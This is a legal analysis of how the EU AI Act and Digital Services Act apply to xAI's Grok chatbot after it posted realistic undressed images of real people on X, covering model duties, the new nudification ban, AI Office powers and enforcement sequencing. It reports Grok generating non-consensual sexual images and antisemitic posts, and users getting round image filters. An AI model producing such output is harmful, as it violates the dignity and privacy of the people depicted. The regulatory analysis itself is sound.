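Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, with some exemptions for open-source models. The provider must document how it trained and tested the model, including the evaluation results, and give this documentation to the AI Office on request. It must also give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. The provider needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including authors' right to opt out of text and data mining, and must publish a summary of the content it used for training. None of these duties would have prevented any of the January images, but the documentation would help an investigator find out what xAI had tested before release.

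Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model falls into this class if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary steps of arithmetic). A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

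Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to:

- evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- record serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

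These duties would have been strong if they had applied to image editing. A tester would have asked Grok to undress someone in a photo, and xAI would arguably have had to send the AI Office an incident report after the first days of January.

But the threshold measures how much computation went into training, which is a poor guide to whether a model will undress people in images, since a fairly small image model can do that. Seck and Maier note that these safeguards apply to image generation only where the model counts as one with systemic risk. xAI has built dedicated image models, and if one of those produced the pictures on X, Article 55 applies only if that model is itself classified as having systemic risk.

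Another difficulty is that providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 comply with the AI Act. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, 24 days before the cut-off. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models treat a provider's later training of the same base model as part of the same model, so updates to Grok 4 may share its extra time, although a new model would get none.

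In any case, the Commission could not have enforced these duties against xAI during the scandal, because its power to do so began on 2 August 2026 (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*).

### The Code of Practice and xAI's signature

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 describes how a provider can meet its duties under Articles 53 and 55. It is voluntary and has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the copyright rules as overreach. It must therefore show in another way that it meets its Article 53 duties. Meta, which also runs a chatbot inside its own social networks, announced that it would not sign any part of the Code.

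The safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk, so xAI's signature suggests that the company expects its most advanced models to be in that class. Signing gives xAI no immunity, because the European Parliament and Council describe such codes as having "limited legal effect" and creating no presumption that a signatory complies with the law. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, the Code also informs the Commission's assessment of whatever alternative non-signatories choose.

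Commitment 8, which xAI accepted, bears on the Grok affair. It requires a provider to decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who gives assurance that it is effective. The provider must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). If the press reports that Vergnolle cites are right, and Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, it is hard to see how xAI was meeting that standard.

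The Code is weak on sexual images, however. It obliges signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Seck and Maier point out that providers must also consider further risks, including intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, but may decide for themselves whether to include these in their assessment and mitigation. xAI could therefore have considered undressing as a risk, decided not to assess or mitigate it, and still have met its commitments under the Code.

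Providers have wide discretion even where the Code requires an assessment. GovAI, a research organisation, found that they can largely choose how to evaluate biological risks and report them to the AI Office, which makes companies' results hard to compare. Martino Lena adds that a safety claim depends on judgements about what "safe" means and when to stop testing, which providers do not have to disclose as decisions. Regulating the model instead of the platform therefore does not remove the problem of self-assessment.

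### Duties for the chatbot

The AI Act regulates Grok as a product more lightly than the model behind it. The product does not ordinarily count as high-risk, so the main rule for it is Article 50, on transparency.

According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*, the article requires providers to make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine and to mark the system's output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and certain AI-written texts on matters of public interest. An account called Grok largely meets the duty to inform people, since few users will mistake it for a human. The law firm Covington reports that the draft guidelines of May 2026 also cover AI agents that interact with people other than those instructing them. That description fits a chatbot whose replies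 appear in threads among people who never called on it.

The provider's marking technique must be effective, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. According to Covington, the draft guidelines confirm that no single marking technique is enough. One reason is that a screenshot removes information stored in the image file, while a pattern hidden in the picture may survive. The marking duty does not apply when the system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter what the user supplied. Editing a photograph to make someone appear undressed is plainly a substantial alteration.

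Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that a company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for missing labels. But a company can avoid that fine by labelling every abusive picture correctly. According to Seck and Maier, the weakness of the AI Act's existing protections strengthened the case for a prohibition.

### The ban on generating intimate images and child sexual abuse material

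The new rule in Article 5 applies to placing an AI system on the EU market, putting it into service, or using it. It covers realistic images, video, audio and similar material. The preamble lists the intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. The person must be depicted realistically, but the scene need not be realistic, so the rule would cover a credible nude of a politician on the moon but not a cartoon.

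The person must have given explicit consent to that particular generation or manipulation. A woman who posts a holiday photograph on X has not consented to an edit of it, and someone who agreed to a nude photograph has not thereby consented to an AI video based on it. The ban does not cover edits, such as a new background, that neither increase the exposure of intimate parts nor change the nature of the sexual activity.

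Many of Grok's bikini pictures fall outside the ban, because the preamble expressly excludes partial nudity where intimate parts do not show. A picture of an ordinary bikini from the front is probably outside the ban, but a picture of a transparent one is not, and a thong seen from behind may count as exposing the buttocks.

For child sexual abuse material, the ban uses the definition in the EU's 2011 directive on the sexual abuse of children. Consent is irrelevant, and wholly synthetic material counts even if no real child is identifiable. But an image must show sexually explicit conduct, or sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes. Some of the roughly 23,000 pictures that the Center for Countering Digital Hate attributed to Grok may fall outside this definition, since the Center also counted children in swimwear.

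A provider breaks the ban if its system is intended to generate this material. Apps advertised as able to undress anyone are the obvious case. A system intended to generate nude images can still be lawful, but its provider must have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. Seck and Maier warned that checking consent could endanger privacy, especially for vulnerable groups such as sex workers.

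The part of the ban covering systems that foreseeably produce the forbidden output was written with general tools like Grok in mind. It applies only if the system's design, training, capabilities or user-facing functions make that output both reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, and if users can get it without significant technical modification. It also applies only if the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent the output and correct misuse that people observe or report. According to *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026), the ban covers only the part of a general chatbot that generates the forbidden content. A regulator could thus require xAI to fix or switch off image editing without banning Grok.

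Had the ban applied in January 2026, foreseeability would have been easy to show, because users were making the requests in public and getting what they asked for without any technical skill. For the @grok account, it would have been harder to establish how many of its pictures went beyond underwear and swimwear. The case against Grok's app and website would have been stronger, since AI Forensics found full nudity and sexual acts there. The ban is therefore most useful for the app and website, where the DSA's coverage is least certain. It may also matter now, because researchers could still generate fake nudes with Grok in June, and xAI has had to meet the new standard since 2 December.

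**Deployers**, those who use a system, face a narrower rule. They break the ban only if they use the system *for the purpose* of generating the forbidden material. An advertising agency does not break it by making ordinary pictures with a badly protected generator, or by producing forbidden material accidentally. If X is a deployer of Grok, it would probably escape this part of the ban, because it does not run the chatbot in order to make nudes. The main responsibility falls on xAI as the provider.

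Stanciuc writes that the ban also covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose. That goes too far, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional activity. A man who uses an app to undress a colleague in a photograph for his own amusement is probably outside the AI Act, which leaves his conduct to criminal law. From 2027, according to Seck and Maier, an EU directive will make it a crime throughout the Union to produce such images and then make them accessible to the public.

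### Is the standard for safeguards too vague?

A company that builds an image tool needs to know when its safeguards are good enough. Seck and Maier found too little detail about this in the proposals, and warned that providers might interpret "effectiveness" differently. They wanted the law to require detailed explanations that independent technologists could test.

The final text gives a partial answer. Under its preamble, safeguards must be reasonable for the system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden output. Providers must take into account known and foreseeable misuse, including ways to get around the safeguards without significant technical changes. Companies that keep control of a system, for example through a platform or a web interface, may also have to monitor and report misuse. xAI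 fits this description because it can see requests to Grok and change the system at any time.

Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, but the preamble accepts ones that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The difference is large at Grok's scale. The @grok account posted 4.4 million images in nine days around New Year, so even if only one in a thousand were abusive, that would be 4,400 images. The preamble also leaves open how good the state of the art has to be. Köver writes that OpenAI and Google block requests for nude pictures of real people, but that users can get around those blocks too. If users can get around the safeguards of every leading system, a provider can match its competitors and still produce many abusive images.

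The alternative, a fixed list of required filters, would soon be out of date, and a company could install the filters without caring whether they worked. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann defended a flexible standard for another reason. They argued that no safeguard is perfect, so companies should be liable for failing to install adequate ones, not whenever someone manages to break their system with considerable effort. They also feared that strict liability would harm open-source development. Legislators largely followed them. Köver explains that if someone strips the safeguards from an open model, the result counts as a new system for which that person is responsible.

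The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced draft guidelines on how the prohibitions work. They complement the Commission's earlier guidelines on banned practices, and anyone can comment on them until 8 January 2027. The Commission published the draft on the day the ban took effect, so companies had to comply before they had final guidance. The Commission calls its earlier guidelines non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the European Union, so final guidelines with the same status will not settle how to interpret the prohibitions.

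I expect the vagueness of "reasonable and adequate" to cause the most trouble for companies that try hard and occasionally fail. It does little to protect a company that releases a tool that undresses people on request, because no reading of the phrase covers having no working safeguard against the most obvious misuse.

### Harmful speech that no prohibition covers

The objection about speech is harder to answer. The AI Act's new ban covers sexual material, and its other prohibitions do not cover most of what people have found alarming in Grok's written replies.

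The AI Act's ban on manipulative AI comes closest to covering chatbot speech. It applies when a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour, impair their ability to make an informed decision, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Some chatbot speech could meet those conditions. In its outline of the Commission's guidelines on the ban, the law firm Abreu Advogados (2025) lists as examples the exploitation of emotional dependency and systems that suggest criminal acts to an individual. A companion chatbot that drew a lonely user into self-harm might well qualify.

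The antisemitic posts that Grok produced in July 2025 probably would not fall under the AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques. They were vile, but nobody has shown that Grok used such a technique to push particular readers into harmful decisions. The replies about "white genocide" in South Africa fit slightly better, because someone had changed Grok's instructions to make it raise the subject. A regulator would still have to prove an effect on behaviour and significant harm, and is unlikely to be able to do so from a few off-topic answers to questions about baseball.

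Supporters of the AI Act reply that prohibitions should be narrow. The European Parliament and Council justify the new bans as "closely tailored" limits on freedom of expression because the bans cover only realistic depictions and make an exception for consent. A ban on chatbots that produce "harmful" speech could hardly be tailored in that way, and it would give officials a great deal of power over political argument.

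They can also point to the model duties. The Code's signatories must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, so xAI has committed to examining whether its most advanced models could distort beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. This does address deliberate persuasion campaigns, but it helps less with a chatbot that simply repeats the hatred in a thread or gets a fact wrong.

It also does not deal well with the cause that xAI identified in July 2025, three lines of instructions that triggered the antisemitic posts. Such instructions belong to the chatbot, the layer for which the AI Act mainly requires transparency. xAI could tell Grok to match the tone of an abusive thread and still meet its Article 50 duties by disclosing that the reply came from an AI and marking the text in machine-readable form.

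## The case for applying both laws in sequence, and the rule adopted in 2026

The AI Act barely addresses harmful but lawful posts, which the DSA covers, and the DSA's heaviest duties do not apply to small nudifying apps, which the AI Act covers. A third view is therefore that the laws are complementary and that Europe has to settle the order in which authorities apply them.

The two laws should be applied to the @grok account in sequence because both cover it at once. Without a set order, X and xAI might run the same tests twice for two teams of officials, receive conflicting instructions, and pay two fines for one failure. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) reports a concern in earlier research that conflicting or duplicate risk assessments could hold back innovation. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council similarly asked authorities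 to avoid "overlaps, inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement".

EU legislators have twice described an order for applying the two laws, in Recital 118 of the AI Act (2024) and Recital 32 of the Digital Omnibus on AI (2026). Both texts are in preambles, which limits their legal effect.

### The presumption in Recital 118

Recital 118 concerns AI models and systems that a company has embedded in a very large online platform, where the DSA's risk management rules already apply. It creates a presumption that the company has met the AI Act's "corresponding obligations", unless significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover "emerge and are identified in such models", as quoted by Hacker and colleagues.

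The word "corresponding" narrows the presumption a good deal. The nearest counterpart in the AI Act to the DSA's duty to assess and reduce risks is Article 55, which covers models with systemic risk. The DSA has no equivalent of the AI Act's requirements for a copyright policy, a summary of training data or machine-readable marking, so the presumption can hardly cover those duties. It does not fit the AI Act's bans either, because a company cannot comply with a ban by assessing the risk of breaking it.

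The presumption benefits xAI even less, because it covers a model only to the extent that the model is embedded in the platform, and Grok also runs outside X. If Grok's models have systemic risk, xAI must carry out a full Article 55 assessment for those other uses, so leaving X out would save it little work.

It is also unclear whether the presumption depends on the platform complying with the DSA. The recital bases it on the fact that the DSA's rules *apply* to the platform, not on whether the platform has followed them. Read literally, the recital would let xAI benefit even if X left Grok out of its annual risk reports, as X did. A court would probably reject that reading, since the presumption makes sense only if somebody has assessed the risk.

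The exception is somewhat circular. It depends on someone identifying a risk that the DSA does not cover, but the most likely way to find one is to evaluate the model, which the presumption excuses the provider from doing. The exception can still apply, because the AI Office can investigate models itself and the AI Act's panel of scientific experts can alert it to dangerous ones. In practice, though, the job of finding such risks shifts from the provider to the regulator.

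A recital helps courts interpret a law's articles but creates no rights or duties. In *Nilsson* (1998), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify departing from a law's provisions. Article 55 makes no exception for models inside very large platforms, so xAI could not use Recital 118 as a complete defence if it had done no evaluation. The recital might still help a court decide how much further testing Article 55 requires when the platform has already tested for the same risk.

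The European Parliament and Council added two binding rules of this kind to the AI Act in 2026. A new paragraph in Article 42 treats certain high-risk AI systems as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if they meet those of the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of digital products. A new paragraph in Article 2 allows the Commission to limit particular duties for high-risk AI in regulated products where the law on those products protects people at least as well. Legislators did not add a similar paragraph for very large platforms in the same amendment, which makes it harder to argue that Recital 118 suspends any AI Act duty.

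The recital may still influence enforcement. The Commission chooses which cases to pursue and would find it awkward to impose a heavy fine for an omission that the recital presumes lawful. A company that had done thorough DSA work could reasonably ask for leniency, but X would have a weak case because its annual reports do not mention Grok.

### Article 75 and the AI Office

The 2026 amendment deals first with who supervises a chatbot like Grok. Parliament passed it by 423 votes to 57 on 16 June, and the AI Office's new competence and powers have applied since 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The AI Office already had some powers over systems built on their provider's own model. Article 75(1) now makes the Office "exclusively competent", so national authorities can no longer bring their own AI Act cases against providers of the systems the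 article covers.

The article gives two separate grounds for this competence:

- The same provider developed both the general-purpose model and the AI system, or two providers in the same undertaking did. (An undertaking, in EU law, is an economic unit that may consist of several companies.)
- The system is integrated into a designated very large online platform or search engine, or is itself such a service.

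Grok meets the first ground wherever it runs, including on its own app and website, because xAI develops both the model and the chatbot. Lawyers can argue about whether Grok is part of X, but the AI Office has authority over it either way. The exceptions to this ground cover fields such as critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, not chatbots on social networks.

The second ground matters more for a platform that takes its chatbot from another company. If a very large platform runs an outside firm's chatbot under that firm's name, the AI Office supervises the firm as the provider of a system integrated into the platform. But Article 75 covers a *deployer* only if it is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking, so a national authority supervises the platform's use of the chatbot. X and xAI belong to the same group, so the AI Office supervises both.

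A national authority that has good reason to suspect a breach can still send the AI Office a reasoned request to look into it. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and state within four months whether it will act. Four months is a very long time given how fast @grok posted images last winter, though the AI Office can answer sooner.

The European Parliament and Council wanted one institution to supervise the platform, the chatbot and the model, so that it would use its powers under both laws coherently. The Commission already supervised general-purpose models and the systemic risks of very large platforms. Since August it has supervised X, the Grok chatbot and its underlying model, though with different teams and under different rules.

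### The "first point of entry"

According to Recital 32, when an AI system is embedded in a very large platform, the "first point of entry" for assessing it is the platform's risk assessment (Article 34), risk-reduction measures (Article 35) and independent audit (Article 37) under the DSA. The AI Office keeps its power to investigate and punish breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

A new Grok feature would go through roughly this sequence. X assesses the feature before launch and sends its report to the Commission. The Commission's DSA team examines the report, the safeguards and, later, the audit. The team may ask the AI Office for its opinion on the outcome of any risk assessment under the AI Act and on whether one of that Act's bans applies. If the feature still breaches the AI Act, the AI Office can open a case.

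The recital concerns the order of assessment. Unlike Recital 118, which the amendment leaves in place, it does not presume compliance. It also mentions "a potential earlier or parallel risk assessment" under the AI Act, so its drafters evidently did not expect xAI to delay its own assessment until X had finished.

It is less clear when the AI Office may step in. "Afterwards" might mean after the breach or after the DSA team has finished its examination, but the first reading is much better. Under Article 75a, the AI Office may open an investigation as soon as it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, and it may use its powers even before that, on its own initiative or after a complaint. The article does not mention the DSA, and a recital cannot add a waiting period that the article lacks. Such a period would also be strange, since it would let a banned product stay on the market while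 officials review a risk report.

The 2026 rule is therefore only partly binding. Article 75 determines which authority acts, but the sequence appears only in a recital, which is not binding. The DSA team could fail to ask for the AI Office's opinion, or the AI Office could open a case on the day of a launch, without breaking any article of the AI Act.

### What changed between the proposal and the final text

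The Commission proposed the first-point-of-entry idea in November 2025, some weeks before the flood of images on X, and it entered the final text almost word for word. Most of the changes concerned the AI Office's role in the arrangement.

| Point | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems built on a company's own model | Same provider for model and system | Same provider, or providers in the same undertaking |
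| Deployers | Not mentioned | Covered if they are also the provider or in the same undertaking |
| DSA assessment as first point of entry | In a recital | In a recital, in nearly the same words |
| The AI Office's enforcement powers | Left largely to a later Commission act | Set out in Articles 75a to 75d |
| Use of information under the other law | Only if the company agrees (recital) | The same recital, plus a limit in Article 75a(8) |
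| Ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent | None | In Article 5 |

The change from "same provider" to "same undertaking" closes a simple loophole. Under the proposal to the European Parliament and Council, a group could have developed its model in one subsidiary and its chatbot in another, then argued that the first ground did not apply.

The enforcement powers matter more. Under the proposal, the AI Office would have had the general powers of a market surveillance authority (a body that checks whether products on sale are lawful), but a later act would have set its fines and procedures. The final text sets out both the powers and the procedures. The AI Office can demand information, order a company to explain its system and give access to it, require it to preserve documents, and inspect business premises in the EU. It can make a company's promises binding, order corrections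 and impose fines. It can add a penalty of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day a company fails to comply. It can also recover the full cost of its work on a breach from the company responsible.

The AI Office must send the company its preliminary findings before it decides, and give the company access to the file on negotiated terms. Under Recital 33, it should not avoid these conditions by relying on a related general power. It can still use general powers that the new articles do not regulate, including the power to take measures against a product on the market. Before it restricts or withdraws a system, it must notify the national authority for the market concerned.

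The law firm A&O Shearman compares the proposal with the European Parliament and Council deal and lists the AI Office's role among the parts adopted "with limited refinements". That fairly describes which systems the AI Office supervises, but it understates the change in enforcement. In the proposal, the second step of the sequence depended on powers that nobody had yet defined and, for Grok's images, on a ban that did not exist.

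A shortage of staff could still weaken that second step. The Commission estimated that the new tasks would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff, 15 of them transferred from other work. The final law requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but doesn't specify a number of staff.

### Limits on sharing information

Suppose the Commission's DSA team obtains X's records of how often Grok refused to undress people. Under Recital 32, the AI Office, which is also part of the Commission, may use those records in a case about the ban only if X agrees.

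There is a good reason for this restriction. When the AI Office requests information, it has to state the legal basis and purpose of the request, so that the company knows what it risks by answering. That statement would mean little if other officials could reuse the answer in a different case, under a different law with a different maximum fine.

Under Article 75a(8), information that the AI Office collects with its new powers "shall be used only for the purpose of" the AI Act. This rule is stricter than the recital because it makes no exception for consent, and narrower because it covers only information that the AI Office collects. On a literal reading, the DSA team could not use xAI's test results from an AI Act case even if xAI agreed. A court might well decide that a company can waive a protection that exists for its benefit, which would reconcile the article with the recital. Either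 way, xAI could give the same documents directly to the DSA team. In the amendment, only the recital covers information passed from a DSA case to the AI Office.

Officials probably do not have to ignore what they have read. In a 1992 case about Spanish banks, the Court of Justice considered a similar limit in competition law. It held that national authorities could not use information from the Commission's inquiries as evidence, but could take it into account when deciding whether to open their own proceedings. If the same reasoning applies here, the limit would mainly cause delay, because the AI Office could open an investigation after seeing the refusal records and then request its own copy. The company could decline an informal request, but a formal decision would be backed by fines.

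Under the consent rule, a company will agree to share a document when that saves it from answering the same question twice, and refuse when the document would help prove a breach. The rule therefore reduces duplication where little is at stake, but not in contested cases.

Article 75a(8) also makes it harder to apply the two laws in sequence. The DSA team may ask the AI Office for an opinion on the chatbot, but the article restricts how far that opinion can draw on what the AI Office learned through its own investigation. The DSA team would most want to know what the AI Office had found out about Grok's filters, but the AI Office could share that less safely than its interpretation of the ban.

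The limits matter less where the evidence is public. Much of what is known about Grok's images comes from studies of posts that researchers collected from X, and both teams can use those studies freely. But only the companies have the prompts, refusals and internal test results.

### Two fines for the same conduct

Article 50 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains the rule against double punishment, which lawyers call *ne bis in idem*. It bars new criminal proceedings against anyone whom a court or authority has already finally convicted or acquitted of the same offence. An administrative fine can count as criminal for this purpose if it is severe and meant to punish. The largest fines under the DSA and for breaching the AI Act's bans could plausibly qualify.

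The first fine does not rule out the second. In *bpost* (2022), a postal regulator and a competition authority had both fined Belgium's postal company. The Court of Justice accepted that two authorities may punish the same conduct under two laws with different aims if clear rules make the double procedure predictable, the authorities coordinate and act close together in time, and the combined penalties match the seriousness of the offence.

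Recital 32 follows much the same approach. Under it, the authorities should exchange views regularly and take into account any final fine on the same provider for the same conduct, so that the overall penalty is proportionate. That instruction would be pointless if a second fine were never possible.

In Grok's case, X and xAI might struggle to show that a second fine punished the same conduct. A DSA fine could punish X for launching image editing without assessing it, while an AI Act fine could punish xAI for supplying a system that lacked adequate safeguards. The companies are different, and arguably so are the failures. X and xAI would answer that they are one group and that both fines concern a single launch. Their argument would be stronger if the DSA fine were for inadequate mitigation, because both cases would then mainly concern the missing filters.

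The protection also applies only once a decision is final, and a fine that a company is still challenging in court is not final. The AI Office could therefore reach its own decision while X was appealing a DSA fine, and the courts might have to adjust the total later.

Companies and officials can avoid much of this by settling. Under Article 75b, the AI Office can make a company's commitments binding and close the case, and the DSA has a similar procedure. A promise to block all sexual edits of real people, with outside testing, could satisfy both teams. The Commission would have to accept it in two separate decisions, which is clumsy but better than having to build two incompatible sets of filters.

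The new bans can also overlap with national criminal law. Recital 15 leaves prosecutors free to act but requires member states to respect the rule against double punishment where an AI Act penalty is criminal in nature.

### Does the order fold the AI Act into the DSA?

Hacker and colleagues think that Recital 118 "collapses AI Act duties onto the DSA". They think the proposal of November 2025 went further by leaving the advance examination of AI in platforms exclusively to the Commission's DSA team.

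They think the DSA captures the risks of AI on platforms better than the AI Act does, because the AI Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced models. But they worry that a platform will treat a chatbot as just another feature, assess how its posts spread, and never examine how the model behaves. They call Grok's sexual images a nearly perfect example of a risk that arises when a company integrates a model into a platform. A review of the model or the platform alone would have missed part of that risk. For example, a test of the model would have shown that it could undress people in images, but not what happens when anyone can ask for this in public, underneath the photograph of the woman concerned.

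They propose a "reciprocal risk analysis" with three parts. The platform reconsiders each of its DSA risks in light of the AI it has added. The AI provider reconsiders the model's risks in the setting where people will use it. Then someone looks for risks that arise only from the combination of the two. For a search engine with a built-in chatbot, this would mean checking how often the model is wrong and how people's search for information changes when millions of them read its answers first. They argue that the DSA's risk management could not come close to covering all the systemic risks of embedded AI without such a combined assessment.

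The reply is that one coordinated assessment avoids duplication. X and xAI would assess image editing once, with the people who know the model and the people who know the platform working together. The Commission would receive one account instead of two that might contradict each other. The DSA is a sensible place to start because its list of risks is broad and its assessment is due before launch. The AI Office can still act against a breach of the AI Act.

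This reply is convincing about assessments, at least in principle. It is less convincing about the AI Act's other duties, where there is no duplication to avoid. Nothing in the DSA repeats the duty to mark images in machine-readable form, and the ban on nudification does not require a report. The claimed savings are also hard to judge, because the estimate in the proposal to the European Parliament and Council, that its changes could save between €297 million and €433 million, covers the whole package, including relief for smaller companies that have nothing to do with platforms.

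The final text answers part of Hacker and colleagues' criticism of the proposal. The word "exclusively" was too strong even for the proposal, which already allowed for an earlier or parallel assessment under the AI Act and for an opinion from the AI Office. The AI Office now also has detailed powers and a ban to enforce, and the DSA has not replaced the duties in the AI Act.

But the central objection still holds, because no article requires the combined assessment that would justify applying the DSA first. X may write its report without consulting xAI's engineers, and the DSA team may review it without consulting the AI Office. If both do so, the single assessment avoids duplication but is incomplete.

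### A worked example

An adult woman in the EU posts a holiday photograph on X. A stranger replies, "@grok, take her clothes off", and the chatbot posts a realistic nude picture of her in response, without her consent. The table is based on the assumption that Grok is part of X and that X is the chatbot's deployer.

| Duty | Who owes it | Authority | January 2026 | After 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
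| Assess the feature's risks and reduce them (DSA, Articles 34 and 35) | X | Commission | Applied | Applies, and is the first point of entry for assessing the chatbot |
| Pay for a yearly independent audit (DSA, Article 37) | X | Commission | Applied | Applies |
| Deal with reports of illegal posts (DSA) | X | Commission or Coimisiún na Meán | Applied | Applies |
| Document the model and respect copyright (AI Act, Article 53) | xAI | AI Office | Applied to newer models, without enforcement | Enforceable for newer models; older ones have until August 2027 |
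| Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risk (AI Act, Article 55) | xAI, if the model has systemic risk | AI Office | As for Article 53 | As for Article 53, subject to the presumption in Recital 118 |
| Make clear that Grok is an AI and mark its images (AI Act, Article 50) | xAI | AI Office | Did not yet apply | Applies |
| Disclose deepfakes (AI Act, Article 50) | X | AI Office | Did not yet apply | Applies |
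| Not supply a system that generates such images without adequate safeguards (AI Act, Article 5) | xAI | AI Office | No such ban | Applies |
| Not use a system for the purpose of generating such images (AI Act, Article 5) | X | AI Office | No such ban | Applies, but is unlikely to catch X |

In January 2026 the Commission had to rely almost entirely on the DSA. It could ask X why it had launched the feature, what it had assessed and why its safeguards had failed. It could not tell xAI that the chatbot was unlawful under the AI Act, because no ban covered it, and it could not enforce the Act's duties for Grok's model. The woman could report the post to X, and national law on privacy, image rights or sexual offences might help her against the stranger.

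If the same thing happens now, the Commission can ask X the same questions, and the AI Office can separately investigate xAI. The woman can complain to the AI Office. One picture would not prove a breach, because the output has to be reproducible. The AI Office would have to repeat the request with other photographs and wording, or appoint outside experts to do so. It could order xAI to explain its filters and preserve its records. If the tests kept producing nudes, it would send xAI its preliminary findings, and could then either accept binding commitments or order a fix and impose a fine. The woman would receive none of the fine, and any compensation would still depend on national law.

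The AI Office would not have to wait for X's risk report, but the report would be useful to the Commission. If X had warned that users would ask for nudes, it would have to explain the missing filter. If X had not, the DSA team would have a good reason to call the assessment inadequate. The AI Office could rely on the unpublished parts of the report only with X's consent or by demanding its own copy.

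If Grok had put the woman in an ordinary bikini instead, the Commission would probably have to rely on X's duties under the DSA and on the labelling rules.

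## Whether the chatbot is part of the platform

The Commission can use its full DSA powers over Grok's bikini pictures only if Grok is in some sense part of X. Article 34 requires X to assess risks that stem from its "service and its related systems". If Grok is neither part of the service nor a related system, X must still deal with the pictures that appear on its network, but it does not have to examine the tool that makes them.

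There are three ways to read Grok's position:

- *A feature of X.* Grok belongs to the service itself, like X's search box.
- *A related system.* Grok is distinct from X, but so closely connected with it that X has to assess it.
- *A separate service.* Grok is another company's product that happens to have an account on X, and X need not assess it any more than it assesses Photoshop.

### The meaning of "related system"

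The DSA does not define "related systems", beyond stating in Article 34 that they include "algorithmic systems", which a chatbot plainly is. Under Recital 84, platforms should focus on systems "that may contribute to the risks", and the recital mentions recommender and advertising systems in particular. Yaşar reads these as examples from before generative AI, and cites the legal scholar Martin Husovec for the view that the DSA does not list every part of a service that can create risk. She also points to Recital 118 of the AI Act, which is based on the assumption that the DSA's risk rules already cover models embedded in a very large platform. One law's preamble cannot define a term in another law, but this recital is decent evidence of how legislators understood the DSA less than two years after adopting it.

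To count as part of a platform, however, a chatbot must be connected to it by more than a contribution to its risks. Phone cameras and rival image generators also contribute to the risk of abusive pictures on X, and nobody expects X to assess those. Yaşar finds further connections between Grok and X in both use and ownership. Users can open Grok and post its output without leaving X. When xAI bought X, Musk announced that the two companies would combine their "data, models, compute, distribution and talent".

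Grok and X are also connected through data, and under Recital 84 platforms should pay attention to related data practices. In April 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2025) opened an inquiry into the use of Europeans' public posts on X to train Grok's models. xAI's *Europe Privacy Policy Addendum* lists public X posts among the data that the company processes to provide its own service, so Grok draws on X even when people use it elsewhere.

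Yaşar has a doubt about her own argument, because content that a platform generates itself does not fit easily into a law written for third-party content. This seems to be a bigger problem for the liability rules than for risk assessment, because X already has to assess its recommender and advertising systems, which do not consist of users' posts either.

Since Article 34 covers both features and related systems, X's yearly assessment should include Grok whichever of the two it is. The distinction matters more for the ad hoc assessment, which a platform must carry out before "deploying functionalities" with a critical impact on its risks. A new image editor that X offers as its own feature is clearly such a functionality. If another company runs Grok as a related system, X could argue that it deployed nothing when that company retrained the model. Because X can remove Grok from its network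 at any time, it could at least require filters as a condition of keeping it there, even if it argues that it cannot build them into another company's chatbot.

### Testing the readings on each version of Grok

In a forthcoming study of the legal and technical links between X and Grok, Vergnolle found that xAI offers Grok in three variants, and concluded that Grok is "either part of X's own service or a related system". These variants are presumably the public @grok account, the chatbot in the tab on X, and the separate app and website. X's image-editing button deserves its own row because the process begins on X and ends outside it.

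| Way of using Grok | Whose terms apply in the EU | Most plausible reading |
|---|---|---|
| Public replies from @grok | X's | Feature of X |
| Chat in the tab on X | X's | Feature of X |
| "Edit image with Grok" button | X's for the button, xAI's for the tool it opens | The button is a feature of X, and the tool is a related system |
| Separate app and website | xAI's | Separate service, but related to X at least where its output returns there |

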